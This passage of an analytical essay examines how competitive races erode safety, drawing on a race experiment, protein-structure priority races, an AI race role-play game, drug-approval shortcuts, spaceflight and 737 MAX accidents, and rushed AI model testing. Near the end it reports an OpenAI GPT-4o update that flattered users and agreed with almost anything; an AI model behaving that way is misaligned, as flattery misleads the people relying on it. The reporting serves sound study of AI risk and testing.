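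The most serious limit of these models is that their authors choose the payoffs, and different payoffs can give different answers, as they did for Roussel and colleagues. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, shows this with sliders that readers set to their own estimates of the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams that know nothing about their capabilities and a µ of 1, an enmity of 0.5 gives no risk, and an enmity of 1 gives an even chance of disaster. Nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing on this scale, and it is not clear how anyone could.

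## What people do under competitive pressure

The competitors in these models calculate and make their best choice, but real people may misjudge the odds, copy each other or panic. Researchers cannot run experiments on governments racing for a weapon. They have instead studied strangers playing for small sums of money, biologists competing for credit, and people acting out an AI race in a game.

### Strangers racing for £2

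*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an online experiment that Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran in 2024 and 2025. They paired strangers and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone furthest won £2, and players who tied split it. Players also earned a few pence per round, and more if they chose Unsafe.

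A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In groups with a 60 percent maximum, a winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the full 60 percent, and one who had done so half the time faced 30 percent.

The table gives a player's expected earnings over nine rounds, the average length of a race, if both players make the same choice throughout.

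| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | £2.19 |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | £0.97 |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | £0.24 |

A player who always chooses Safe against an Unsafe rival gets only 11 pence. When the maximum risk is 10 percent, Unsafe therefore pays better whatever the rival does. When it is 60 or 90 percent, two Unsafe players do much worse than two Safe ones. But players can also switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, they are tempted to choose Unsafe once, because a single Unsafe choice is enough to win and, in a race of nine rounds, carries only a 10 percent risk even when the maximum is 90 percent.

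Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 players, 44 percent of them from South Africa. Before collecting data, they registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to affect how often that player chose Unsafe.

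Both predictions were wrong. After the first round, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe that often had about an even chance of losing everything. Players' attitudes to risk made no clear difference either.

Players with a maximum risk of 10 percent chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, so the size of the risk may matter somewhat. But the researchers added this group later, and 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. When they allowed for nationality and other personal differences, the effect of the maximum risk was not statistically significant.

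The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some by luck.

Players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had, and this was the clearest pattern. In the fullest analysis, the coefficient for the rival's last move is 0.607 (p = 0.002). If a player had just chosen Safe and was about level with the rival, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time.

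The preregistered type of analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. It gives a lower coefficient of 0.282, which just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057), so some of the apparent copying may be a difference between pairs. But the computer matched players at random, and a pair can become reckless because its players provoke each other.

The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is thinner. When both players had just chosen Safe, the coefficient for being a step ahead is -0.296 (p = 0.048), meaning the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. If the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round, the coefficient shrinks to -0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. These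 results only modestly support the models in which the country behind gambles.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which some players copy their rival's last move. It roughly reproduces the results, but they designed it after seeing the data, and it fits best when earnings have little influence on which strategies spread.

In this experiment, a setback took money only from a winner who had chosen Unsafe. The experiment therefore did not test how people behave when the risk is shared, which is the main moral objection to racing. People might take more care if they could hurt someone else, or less if someone else bore part of the loss. Researchers could test this by making a setback take money from both players and from a third person who had no say.

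Every player also had a rival, so the results cannot show whether competition itself made anyone less careful. Leo Tiokhin and Maxime Derex tested this in a 2019 experiment in which players gathered information before guessing an answer. Players who could lose the reward to a faster rival gathered less information and made more mistakes than those who could not.

### Racing to publish a protein

Scientists race each other for credit all the time, and structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, leave unusually good records. The economists Hill and Stein (2025) studied them in *Race to the Bottom*. A structural biologist grows a crystal of a protein, passes X-rays through it and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Taking longer usually produces a better structure, but it also gives a rival more time to publish first.

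Journals require biologists to deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps each one hidden until about the time of publication. Hill and Stein used its records to measure four things:

| | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Potential | The citations a structure should attract, predicted from facts known in advance, such as the type of protein, the species and the number of earlier papers on it |
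| Competition | Whether a second team had already deposited the same or nearly the same protein when the first team's structure came out |
| Completion time | The time from taking the X-ray data to depositing the structure |
| Quality | How detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data held back as a check, and how few of its bond angles are implausible |

The archive calculates or checks the quality scores itself, so the biologists cannot inflate them. The other measures are rougher, because the predictions explain only about 18 percent of the variation in citations and the completion time leaves out the months or years spent growing crystals.

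Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. About 6 percent of the low-potential proteins were in a race, and the share was nearly 4 percentage points higher for the high-potential ones. Biologists finished the structures of the high-potential proteins about two and a half months faster, but those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

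The difference in quality may arise partly because important proteins are harder to solve, but adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts how hard a protein is to model, shrinks the difference by only about a tenth. For a better test, Hill and Stein studied structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to solve many different kinds of protein. These groups published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, so they had less reason to care about being first.

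The two kinds of scientist did about equally good work on low-potential proteins. Quality fell for both as potential rose, but much more steeply for the scientists who cared about priority. Competition explains this difference if high-potential proteins would otherwise have been equally difficult for both groups. On that assumption, competition sped up high-potential structures by over four months and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average structure to about the 34th percentile.

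The structural-genomics groups usually finished more than a year sooner than the other groups, partly because they seldom stopped to write a paper. But unlike the others, they spent slightly longer on important proteins than on unimportant ones.

Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists how they would finish an imaginary project. Those told that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing planned to take 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that there was probably no rival. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on an index of six precautions. Thousands of scientists in nine other fields gave broadly similar answers, though fewer than one in ten of the scientists invited replied. These answers show only what people expect to do, and some may not want to admit that they would skip a check.

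### The price of hurrying

A rough structure may be enough to show what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein requires more detail. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories fell short of a suggested standard for detail in the X-ray data. Other scientists often solve the structure of an important protein again, and Hill and Stein found that this later work recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing. But the first improvement took an average of 3.1 years and usually required a new crystal and a new experiment.

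They estimated that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The low figure covers about 19,000 repeat structures that fully repaired the lost quality, at $80,000 each. The high figure covers all of the roughly 55,000 repeats, at $160,000 each. The low end is more believable, because scientists also solve a protein's structure again for other reasons, such as seeing how a drug attaches to it.

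These figures also leave out the value of getting a rough answer early. The first paper to describe the spike protein of the Covid-19 virus appeared in early 2020, when vaccine developers badly needed it, and few would have wanted to wait several months for a sharper picture. In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), Hill said of the cost of repeating work that "in some ways, we're probably happy as a society to bear" it. That is reasonable for proteins, because someone can always solve a protein's structure again, but it is a poor guide to technologies whose first serious failure could kill people.

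### What second place costs

If how much people hurry depends on the prize, the gap between the winner's reward and the runner-up's matters. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which a second team had deposited its structure before the first team's came out. Both teams had finished the work, so differences in what happened to them afterwards mostly reflect who came first.

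The penalty for losing was modest. The losing paper was 2.6 percent less likely to be published and nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top ten journal. It received 21 percent fewer citations than the winner, or 44 percent of the pair's total. Losing was worse for beginners, whose later work received 34 percent fewer citations, compared with 16 percent for experienced scientists.

Being well known could matter more than being first. When a laboratory with a strong reputation beat a lesser-known one, it got 65 percent of the citations. When the lesser-known laboratory won, it got 46 percent, less than the team it had beaten.

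Biologists thought that losing was much more likely and more costly than it was. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project:

| | What biologists expected | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations | 59% | 21% |

The comparison is a little unfair, because very promising projects attract more rivals. Among similarly promising projects in the archive, the chance of losing was about 8 percent. The records also count only rivals with nearly identical proteins, while biologists might also worry about looser overlaps. Even so, the fear seems exaggerated, and scientists who expect to lose most of the credit have more reason to hurry than the actual split of credit would give them. Hill and Stein suggest that better information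 might ease the pressure, but they did not test whether seeing the true figures would slow biologists down.

Governments sometimes overestimate their rivals too, as the Americans did with the missile gap, though they had underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb project.

### Acting out an AI race

Role-playing games come closer to the decisions that governments would face. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players act as the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. Afterwards, a specialist interviewed the three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

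The games' facilitators reported that companies usually ended up racing. Companies told governments how much they cared about safety but often gave it low priority in private. Players spied constantly and stole AI models. Competitors tended to form an American bloc and a Chinese one, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Agreements to slow down usually required a government to step in, and players often cheated on them. Yet the games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between rivals.

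This is a record of what three experienced people remembered, and it can't show how likely any of these events would be in reality. The game puts its players in something like a race from the start, so their racing is not surprising. One of its purposes is to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, which may lead players to expect a disaster and act accordingly. Players also lose nothing if their imaginary country starts a war. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other. Americans probably find it harder still to play a Chinese leader.

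Role play is better at raising possibilities that an analyst working alone would miss. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped run American crisis games during the Cold War, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. Other players in a game may think of them. One such possibility is that a company promises the government safety but neglects it in private. Models that treat each side as a single decision-maker cannot represent this, but a regulator should plan for it.

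### From biologists to governments

All three kinds of evidence suggest that people pay close attention to what they think a rival is doing. Their responses to falling behind differed. Some players in the experiment took more risks, while the losing bloc in the games often attacked.

Hill and Stein studied teams of biologists that had collected their X-ray data but were still working when a rival published the structure of the same protein. The teams that carried on took 1.4 years longer than teams that had already deposited their structures when a rival published first. The teams that carried on also tended to add more proteins to the paper, say more about what the protein does, and use the rival's structure to help build their own.

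These biologists already knew they had lost, so they no longer had a reason to rush. They could also still earn a good share of the credit by doing something slightly different, while a losing player in the experiment got none of the £2. Perhaps people who fall behind behave better when second place is worth having. This is a guess, since neither study varied how competitors divided the prize, but it fits the idea that smaller prizes make races safer.

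The online players are a weak substitute for governments because they were strangers competing for £2 over a few minutes, with no advisers, no voters and no way to talk to each other. The biologists are more like some of the people in a technology race, such as engineers at AI companies or weapons laboratories. They are skilled professionals doing their real jobs, they know far more about the work than outsiders do, and their careers depend on the result. An engineer's private decision to skip a check may matter as much as her government's policy.

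Presidents and ministers can ask for a second opinion, send inspectors or telephone the other side, which the biologists could not easily do with a secret rival. They also have more to fear from a disaster, which might make them more careful than someone risking £2. But a government may rush for reasons that no biologist has, such as an election or the fear of invasion, and the people who advise it may work for organizations that want the race to continue.

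## How tests and safety reviews are shortened

Developers in a hurry rarely skip testing altogether. They shorten it, and some ways of doing so cost much more safety than others.

Drug trials show the difference well because they have clear stages. After laboratory and animal tests, a company usually gives a new drug to a few dozen people to find a safe dose (phase 1). It then tries the drug on perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work (phase 2). In phase 3, it measures the benefits and the more common side effects, often in 300 to 3,000 people. A regulator reviews the results, and some studies continue once the drug is on sale (phase 4).

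| Way to save time | Example in drug testing | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Run steps in parallel | Start phase 3 before phase 2 has finished | Money if the drug fails, and the chance to learn from one stage before exposing more people |
| Add reviewers | Hire more scientists to read the results | Money, and some experience if the new staff are beginners |
| Test fewer cases | Enroll 3,000 people instead of 30,000 | The ability to notice rare harms |
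| Accept weaker evidence | Require one large trial instead of two | Confidence that the drug works |
| Test after release | Approve the drug, then study the patients who take it | Protection for the first patients, who may not realize that the testing is unfinished |

Running steps in parallel and adding reviewers can save time without reducing the evidence a regulator has. These measures mostly cost money, which a government in a race usually has. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that favors faster innovation, draws on a study of the "breakthrough" label that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives to promising drugs. Companies whose drugs receive the label get more advice from senior FDA staff. The study found that the label shortened the later stages of development by about a fifth, with no sign that the drugs were less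 safe.

### What a smaller trial misses

Suppose a drug seriously harms 1 person in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it in a trial. Each person has a 0.9999 chance of avoiding the harm, so the chance that they all avoid it and the trial misses it is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74 percent. If half of the 3,000 volunteers get a placebo instead, only 1,500 take the drug and the chance of missing the harm rises to 86 percent.

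If a drug harms one in 10,000 patients, a company would need to give it to about 30,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case. Doctors could easily mistake a single case for bad luck. But if 10 million patients later use the drug, it will harm about 1,000 of them.

MDedge, a medical news service, reported that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Even a careful regulator therefore leaves the search for rare harms until after release.

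Accepting weaker evidence creates a different problem by letting useless drugs through. The FDA traditionally wanted two successful large trials. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) calculated that a drug that does nothing has about a 250 in 10,000 chance of looking helpful in one trial, but only about a 6 in 10,000 chance of looking helpful in two (2.5 percent of 2.5 percent).

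Requiring one trial instead of two matters more when more of the drugs tested are useless. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach large trials, and each trial identifies 90 percent of the drugs that work. If only 100 of them work, regulators who require one trial will approve 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones, so about a fifth of the approved drugs do nothing. If they require two trials, they will approve 81 good drugs and probably no useless ones. If 500 of the 1,000 work, only about 3 percent of the drugs approved after one trial are useless.

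Prasad and Makary, who were both senior FDA officials, argued that modern drugs are more like the second group, because scientists now understand how a drug works before they test it and can check its effects on the body in other ways. They also pointed out that a badly designed trial is still misleading when repeated. These are good arguments for some drugs. The FDA approved the leukemia drug imatinib in 2001 based on blood counts, and its effect later showed up in national death rates. But companies tend to think they understand their own drugs, which is why the second trial was useful.

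Sometimes a regulator accepts weaker evidence and asks for the rest later. Under the FDA's accelerated approval program, a cancer drug may go on sale because it shrinks tumors, while the company continues to study whether patients live longer. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* followed 52 new cancer drugs that entered the market this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were new warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. A healthy person taking a vaccine has more to lose from weaker evidence than someone dying of cancer, who might gladly accept the uncertainty.

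### Two Covid-19 vaccines

Russia registered Sputnik V on August 11, 2020, before any other country had approved a Covid-19 vaccine for general use. Its developers had tested it on 76 people, and the large trial did not begin until a few weeks later. A trial that small has almost an even chance of missing a harm that affects 1 person in 100, and it cannot show whether a vaccine prevents disease.

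The Russian government treated the registration as a victory. It named the vaccine Sputnik V, after the first satellite, and the head of the state fund that paid for the vaccine compared its registration to the satellite's launch in 1957.

Pfizer and BioNTech were also in a hurry, but they saved time mainly by overlapping their work. They wrote one plan for all three trial phases, tested several versions of the vaccine at once, and started the large trial in late July, about three months after injecting the first volunteer. Pfizer manufactured doses before it knew whether the vaccine worked, and would have had to throw them away if it had failed.

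About 43,000 people took part in the trial, and half of them received a placebo. By November, 170 volunteers in the main analysis had caught Covid-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine was about 95 percent effective. The FDA also insisted that at least half the volunteers be followed for two months after their second dose. Britain authorized the vaccine on December 2 and the FDA on December 11.

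The pandemic itself accounted for some of the time saved. A trial of this kind has to wait for people to fall ill, and in the autumn of 2020 they did so quickly. A developer could not repeat that schedule for a rare disease, even if it hired more scientists.

The trial's 43,000 volunteers were too few to reveal every harm. In 2021, doctors found that the vaccine occasionally causes inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. American health officials counted about 41 cases for every million second doses of this and Moderna's similar vaccine among males aged 12 to 29. Most patients recovered quickly. Only a minority of the trial's volunteers were young men who got the vaccine, so nobody could have expected the trial to detect this risk. The authorities found it because they kept monitoring for harms once the vaccine was in use.

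Sputnik V turned out well too. In February 2021 its developers reported that it was 91.6 percent effective, although outside scientists complained of inconsistencies in the figures and asked to see the full data. But Russia gained little by registering it early, since Moscow opened its vaccination clinics on December 5, 2020, only three days before Britain began vaccinating. The early registration may also have damaged public confidence. In a Levada Center poll in early 2021, 62 percent of Russians said they did not want the vaccine, though many of them distrusted their government anyway.

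### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A regulator may have to hurry even without a foreign rival. In the 1980s, patients and companies complained that the FDA took too long, and in 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to decide on nearly all applications within 12 months for ordinary drugs, later reduced to 10, and within 6 months for the most important ones. The extra reviewers should make reviews better, but the deadlines might make them worse.

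*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that the FDA approved many drugs in the last two months before a deadline, and that these drugs were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA objected that the paper's data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted missing four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious the FDA puts on a label, but said that the agency's own records omitted many more.

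The gap was slightly smaller after the correction. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, severe problems affected 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of the other 226, compared with 14 and 3 percent in the original figures. The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so a few disputed warnings could change the result considerably.

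In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the question again with more drugs. They found that under the six-month deadline, a drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such rush before the deadlines were introduced. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Withdrawals are rare, so the second figure is especially uncertain. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that reviewers ran out of time for the final discussions, when they settle the wording of warnings and decide how to manage known risks.

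FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli were still not convinced. They replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 data also contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected for both, the link was no longer statistically significant.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), by a separate group at Yale led by Joseph Ross, examined 222 drugs and other treatments from 2001 to 2010. It found that those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems. But treatments reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate, so speed alone was not the problem. The FDA probably finished quickly with treatments that had clear evidence and few side effects, and was still debating the difficult ones as the deadline approached. If so, some of the extra risk came from the treatments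 themselves rather than from rushed reviews.

Comparing approvals by month helps avoid this difficulty, since a drug is unlikely to be more dangerous simply because its review ends in December. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea together gave nearly 19 percent of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose in Asia before the Lunar New Year but not Thanksgiving, and in the United States before Thanksgiving but not the Lunar New Year. No rule required this timing, and regulators seem to want to finish pending work before a holiday.

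The drugs they approved in these rushes later had more reported side effects, including more deaths. Cohen and colleagues found that the drugs approved in December were no newer or more complicated than others. Companies also did not seem to be timing their applications to benefit from a hasty review.

Cohen and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this haste causes 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. They could not measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, a little haste might do more good than harm. Even then, regulators would have no reason to be less cautious only in December, and they could fix that by spreading their work more evenly over the year.

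### Apollo 1, Soyuz 1 and the 737 MAX

Accident inquiries describe haste in more detail than statistics can, but they do not always ask what caused it.

On January 27, 1967, a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 while they were rehearsing a launch on the ground. Their cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure and a lot of flammable material, and its hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. NASA had not classified the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket had no fuel in it. The spacecraft had arrived in Florida with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished.

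NASA's review board found bad wiring, poor workmanship and weak quality control. It thought Apollo's managers had concentrated on the hard problems of spaceflight and neglected ordinary questions of crew safety. It did not blame competition with the Soviet Union. Gene Kranz, one of the flight directors, put more blame on the pace of the work, and later recalled telling his staff that they had been "too gung ho about the schedule." NASA spent the next 20 months redesigning the spacecraft before flying another crew, and still reached the Moon first.

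Soyuz 1 crashed three months after the Apollo fire and killed its pilot, Vladimir Komarov. All three earlier uncrewed test flights had serious failures. One spacecraft destroyed itself, one burned on the launch pad when its escape rocket fired, and one came down with a hole in its heat shield and sank through the ice of the Aral Sea. The Soviet government launched a crewed flight anyway. It had not put anyone in space for two years, during which the Americans had flown ten crewed missions.

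The Soviet commission that investigated the Soyuz 1 crash found that the main parachute had stuck in its container and the reserve had then tangled. The government kept the details of this technical explanation secret for years. Historians have been much more willing to blame political pressure for a success, and the three failed tests are good evidence for their view. One more test might not have saved Komarov, however, since the parachute on the previous flight had opened. A popular story that engineers had listed 203 faults before the launch comes from a book that historians of the Soviet space program do not trust.

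The strongest official evidence against competition concerns the Boeing 737 MAX. In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but after American Airlines decided to buy hundreds of Airbus planes, Boeing chose to put new engines on the 737 instead. This was quicker and cheaper, and pilots who already flew the 737 would need little new training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots had to train in a simulator.

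The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. When the sensor gave false readings, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly. A Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed 157.

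In September 2020, the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported, as one of their main findings, that "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and keep to its schedule. They also criticized the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for letting Boeing employees carry out much of the safety review on its behalf. A panel appointed by the transportation secretary had been less critical. It concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures, and it defended delegating work to manufacturers.

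Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine causes of the Lion Air crash, including reliance on a single sensor, a badly adjusted replacement part and Boeing's assumptions about how fast pilots would react. They did not list competition with Airbus, but that doesn't mean they thought it was unimportant. Their job was to find faults that someone could fix, and a safety agency cannot recommend that manufacturers stop competing.

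Airbus was in the same competition and had no comparable disaster with the A320neo, so rivalry alone does not explain what happened. But Airbus was ahead, and in several of the models described earlier, a competitor slightly behind takes the most risks.

### Racing China for drug trials

American officials now use competition with China as a reason to speed up medical research. In June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, published *Operation Trialblazer*, a plan to keep early drug trials in the United States. The plan warned that other countries were "winning the race for the investment and intellectual capital" that follow such trials. China's share of the world's phase 1 trials passed the American share in 2021. In 2024, China registered more than 7,100 trials of all kinds, 39 percent of the world's total. In August 2026, the FDA's *America Must Address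 Early Clinical Development* added that phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States, compared with nine months in China.

The planned changes include all five ways of saving time:

| Way to save time | American changes in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Run steps in parallel | The FDA would review parts of an application as they arrive, instead of waiting for the whole |
| Add reviewers | Hospitals, universities and research companies would help to prepare and check applications |
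| Test fewer cases | Companies could sometimes test a drug on one animal species instead of two, or skip the animal tests |
| Accept weaker evidence | One large trial, with supporting evidence, would usually be enough for approval |
| Test after release | The FDA would collect more data on drugs that are already on sale |

Some of this shortening should do no harm. Companies often send the FDA more information than it wants because they are afraid it will stop their trial. A company planning a short first trial, for example, does not need to prove that its drug will last for years on a shelf. HHS thinks clearer rules could save companies 6 to 12 months.

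HHS's figures also suggest that the FDA's safety review is not the main delay. The FDA has 30 days to object to a first trial, a period HHS calls comparable to those in China and Australia. Ethics committees and contract negotiations can then add as much as 13 months. Faster contract negotiations at hospitals could help the United States catch up without changing any safety tests.

The use of outside reviewers calls for more caution because they would advise companies on the same applications they help check, and some are research firms whose income comes from drug companies. The FDA would still make the decision, but the FAA also had the final say on the 737 MAX. The pilot program formally began on September 15 (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*), so there has been little time for results.

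HHS acknowledges that China's faster route for some new treatments comes "with some tradeoffs around oversight and quality control." An American company can already use this route by running its first trial in China. If the United States then relaxes its own rules to win the trial back, China has a reason to relax its rules further. So far, however, the United States has promised in its plan to keep its safety and ethical standards.

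The change to a single large trial is smaller than it sounds, since BioPharma Dive reported that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 already relied on one. Prasad and Makary announced it as the default in a medical journal in February 2026. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former officials worried about how the FDA had developed and announced the policy. In June, HHS said that the FDA had issued draft guidance to the same effect. Makary had left the agency by then, and RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* describes his acting successor's retreat from policies announced in journals. The draft guidance is therefore a better sign of the FDA's position than the journal article.

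Makary also tried to shorten the final review. In June 2025 he introduced vouchers that promised companies a decision in one to two months if their drugs served national priorities, such as moving manufacturing to the United States. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers." *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the FDA awarded 22 vouchers, but none since Makary left in May 2026. HHS says the program continues.

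### Testing AI before release

AI companies have had much more freedom than drug companies to decide how long to test. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In the safety document it published with the model, the company gave the risk of "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards" as one reason for taking so long.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models, compared with months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that testers had found some of that model's dangerous abilities only after two months. People who knew about the change blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

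The outside evaluator METR tested OpenAI's o3 before its release. METR wrote that it had done so "in a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software, and warned that the model might be more capable than the tests showed.

OpenAI's point about automation is fair. If a model does something dangerous in 1 conversation in 10,000, a test of 3,000 conversations has a 74 percent chance of missing it, just as a trial of 3,000 patients would for a side effect that rare. But a company can run a million test conversations overnight, which is impossible with patients. Deciding what to look for and judging whether an unusual answer is dangerous take longer, and more computers help less with this work. Once hundreds of millions of people use a model, they will quickly put it in situations that no tester imagined.

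On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. The company began to withdraw it three days later and then published an account of its mistake. The update had done well in automated tests and users in a small trial had liked it, but some expert testers had thought that the model's behavior seemed slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to rely on the test and trial results. It did not blame competition. Testing after release is less dangerous for some AI than for an airplane because a company can quickly withdraw a faulty update, but it cannot take back a model once it has published the weights for anyone to download.

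The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety rules, also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and announce its decision publicly, and its protections would have to remain stronger than the competitor's. These conditions limited how far OpenAI could relax its requirements, but a less careful competitor could still lead it to weaken its safeguards.

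The European Union has postponed some AI safety requirements rather than shortening the tests. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and test high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, before selling them. Most of these requirements were to begin in August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices in August 2027. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards were not ready and that simpler rules would help European companies compete.

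The first argument has some merit, since a company can't easily meet an unfinished standard. But the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change them significantly. The delay therefore gives companies more time to sell systems that may never have to meet the full requirements.

There is now also some pressure for more testing, as with the White House accord on safety audits. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law requiring qualified outsiders to test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The government could block a model that failed. He uses the FAA as his example, and would let either a public agency or private firms under government inspection do the tests.

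In the same essay, Amodei asks drug regulators to prepare for less testing. He expects AI to produce safer and more effective drugs, and wants agencies to accept computer predictions in place of some animal tests and trial volunteers once the predictions are reliable. His position is consistent if AI models are becoming more dangerous and drugs are becoming safer, but the change would also benefit a company that sells AI to drug researchers.

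His proposal for AI would leave important details to settle. The 737 MAX also had to pass a government review, but Boeing's own employees did much of that work. An outside evaluator of AI would need enough time to find problems that take two months to appear, and the freedom to fail a model without losing its next contract.

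## Whether competition can justify less testing

People who want to shorten a test usually argue either that people will die or be worse off because of the delay, no matter who finishes first, or that the delay will let a rival win. In a race it is easy to make both arguments at once, but they justify different things.

Suppose a country can test a new vaccine for six months or for twelve. The disease kills 2,000 people a month, and a working vaccine would stop the deaths at once. There is a 5 percent chance that the vaccine has a dangerous flaw that only the longer test would find. If the country releases a flawed vaccine, it will kill 10,000 people before doctors notice the flaw and withdraw it.

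The short test has a 95 percent chance of saving 12,000 lives, an average of 11,400, and a 5 percent chance of losing 10,000, an average of 500. The short test is clearly better, even though the country has no rival yet. But if the vaccine contained a live virus that spread from person to person, nobody could withdraw it. The longer test would then be better if the flaw would kill more than 228,000 people.

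Adding a rival can weaken the case for haste. Suppose a rival will finish a sound vaccine after nine months:

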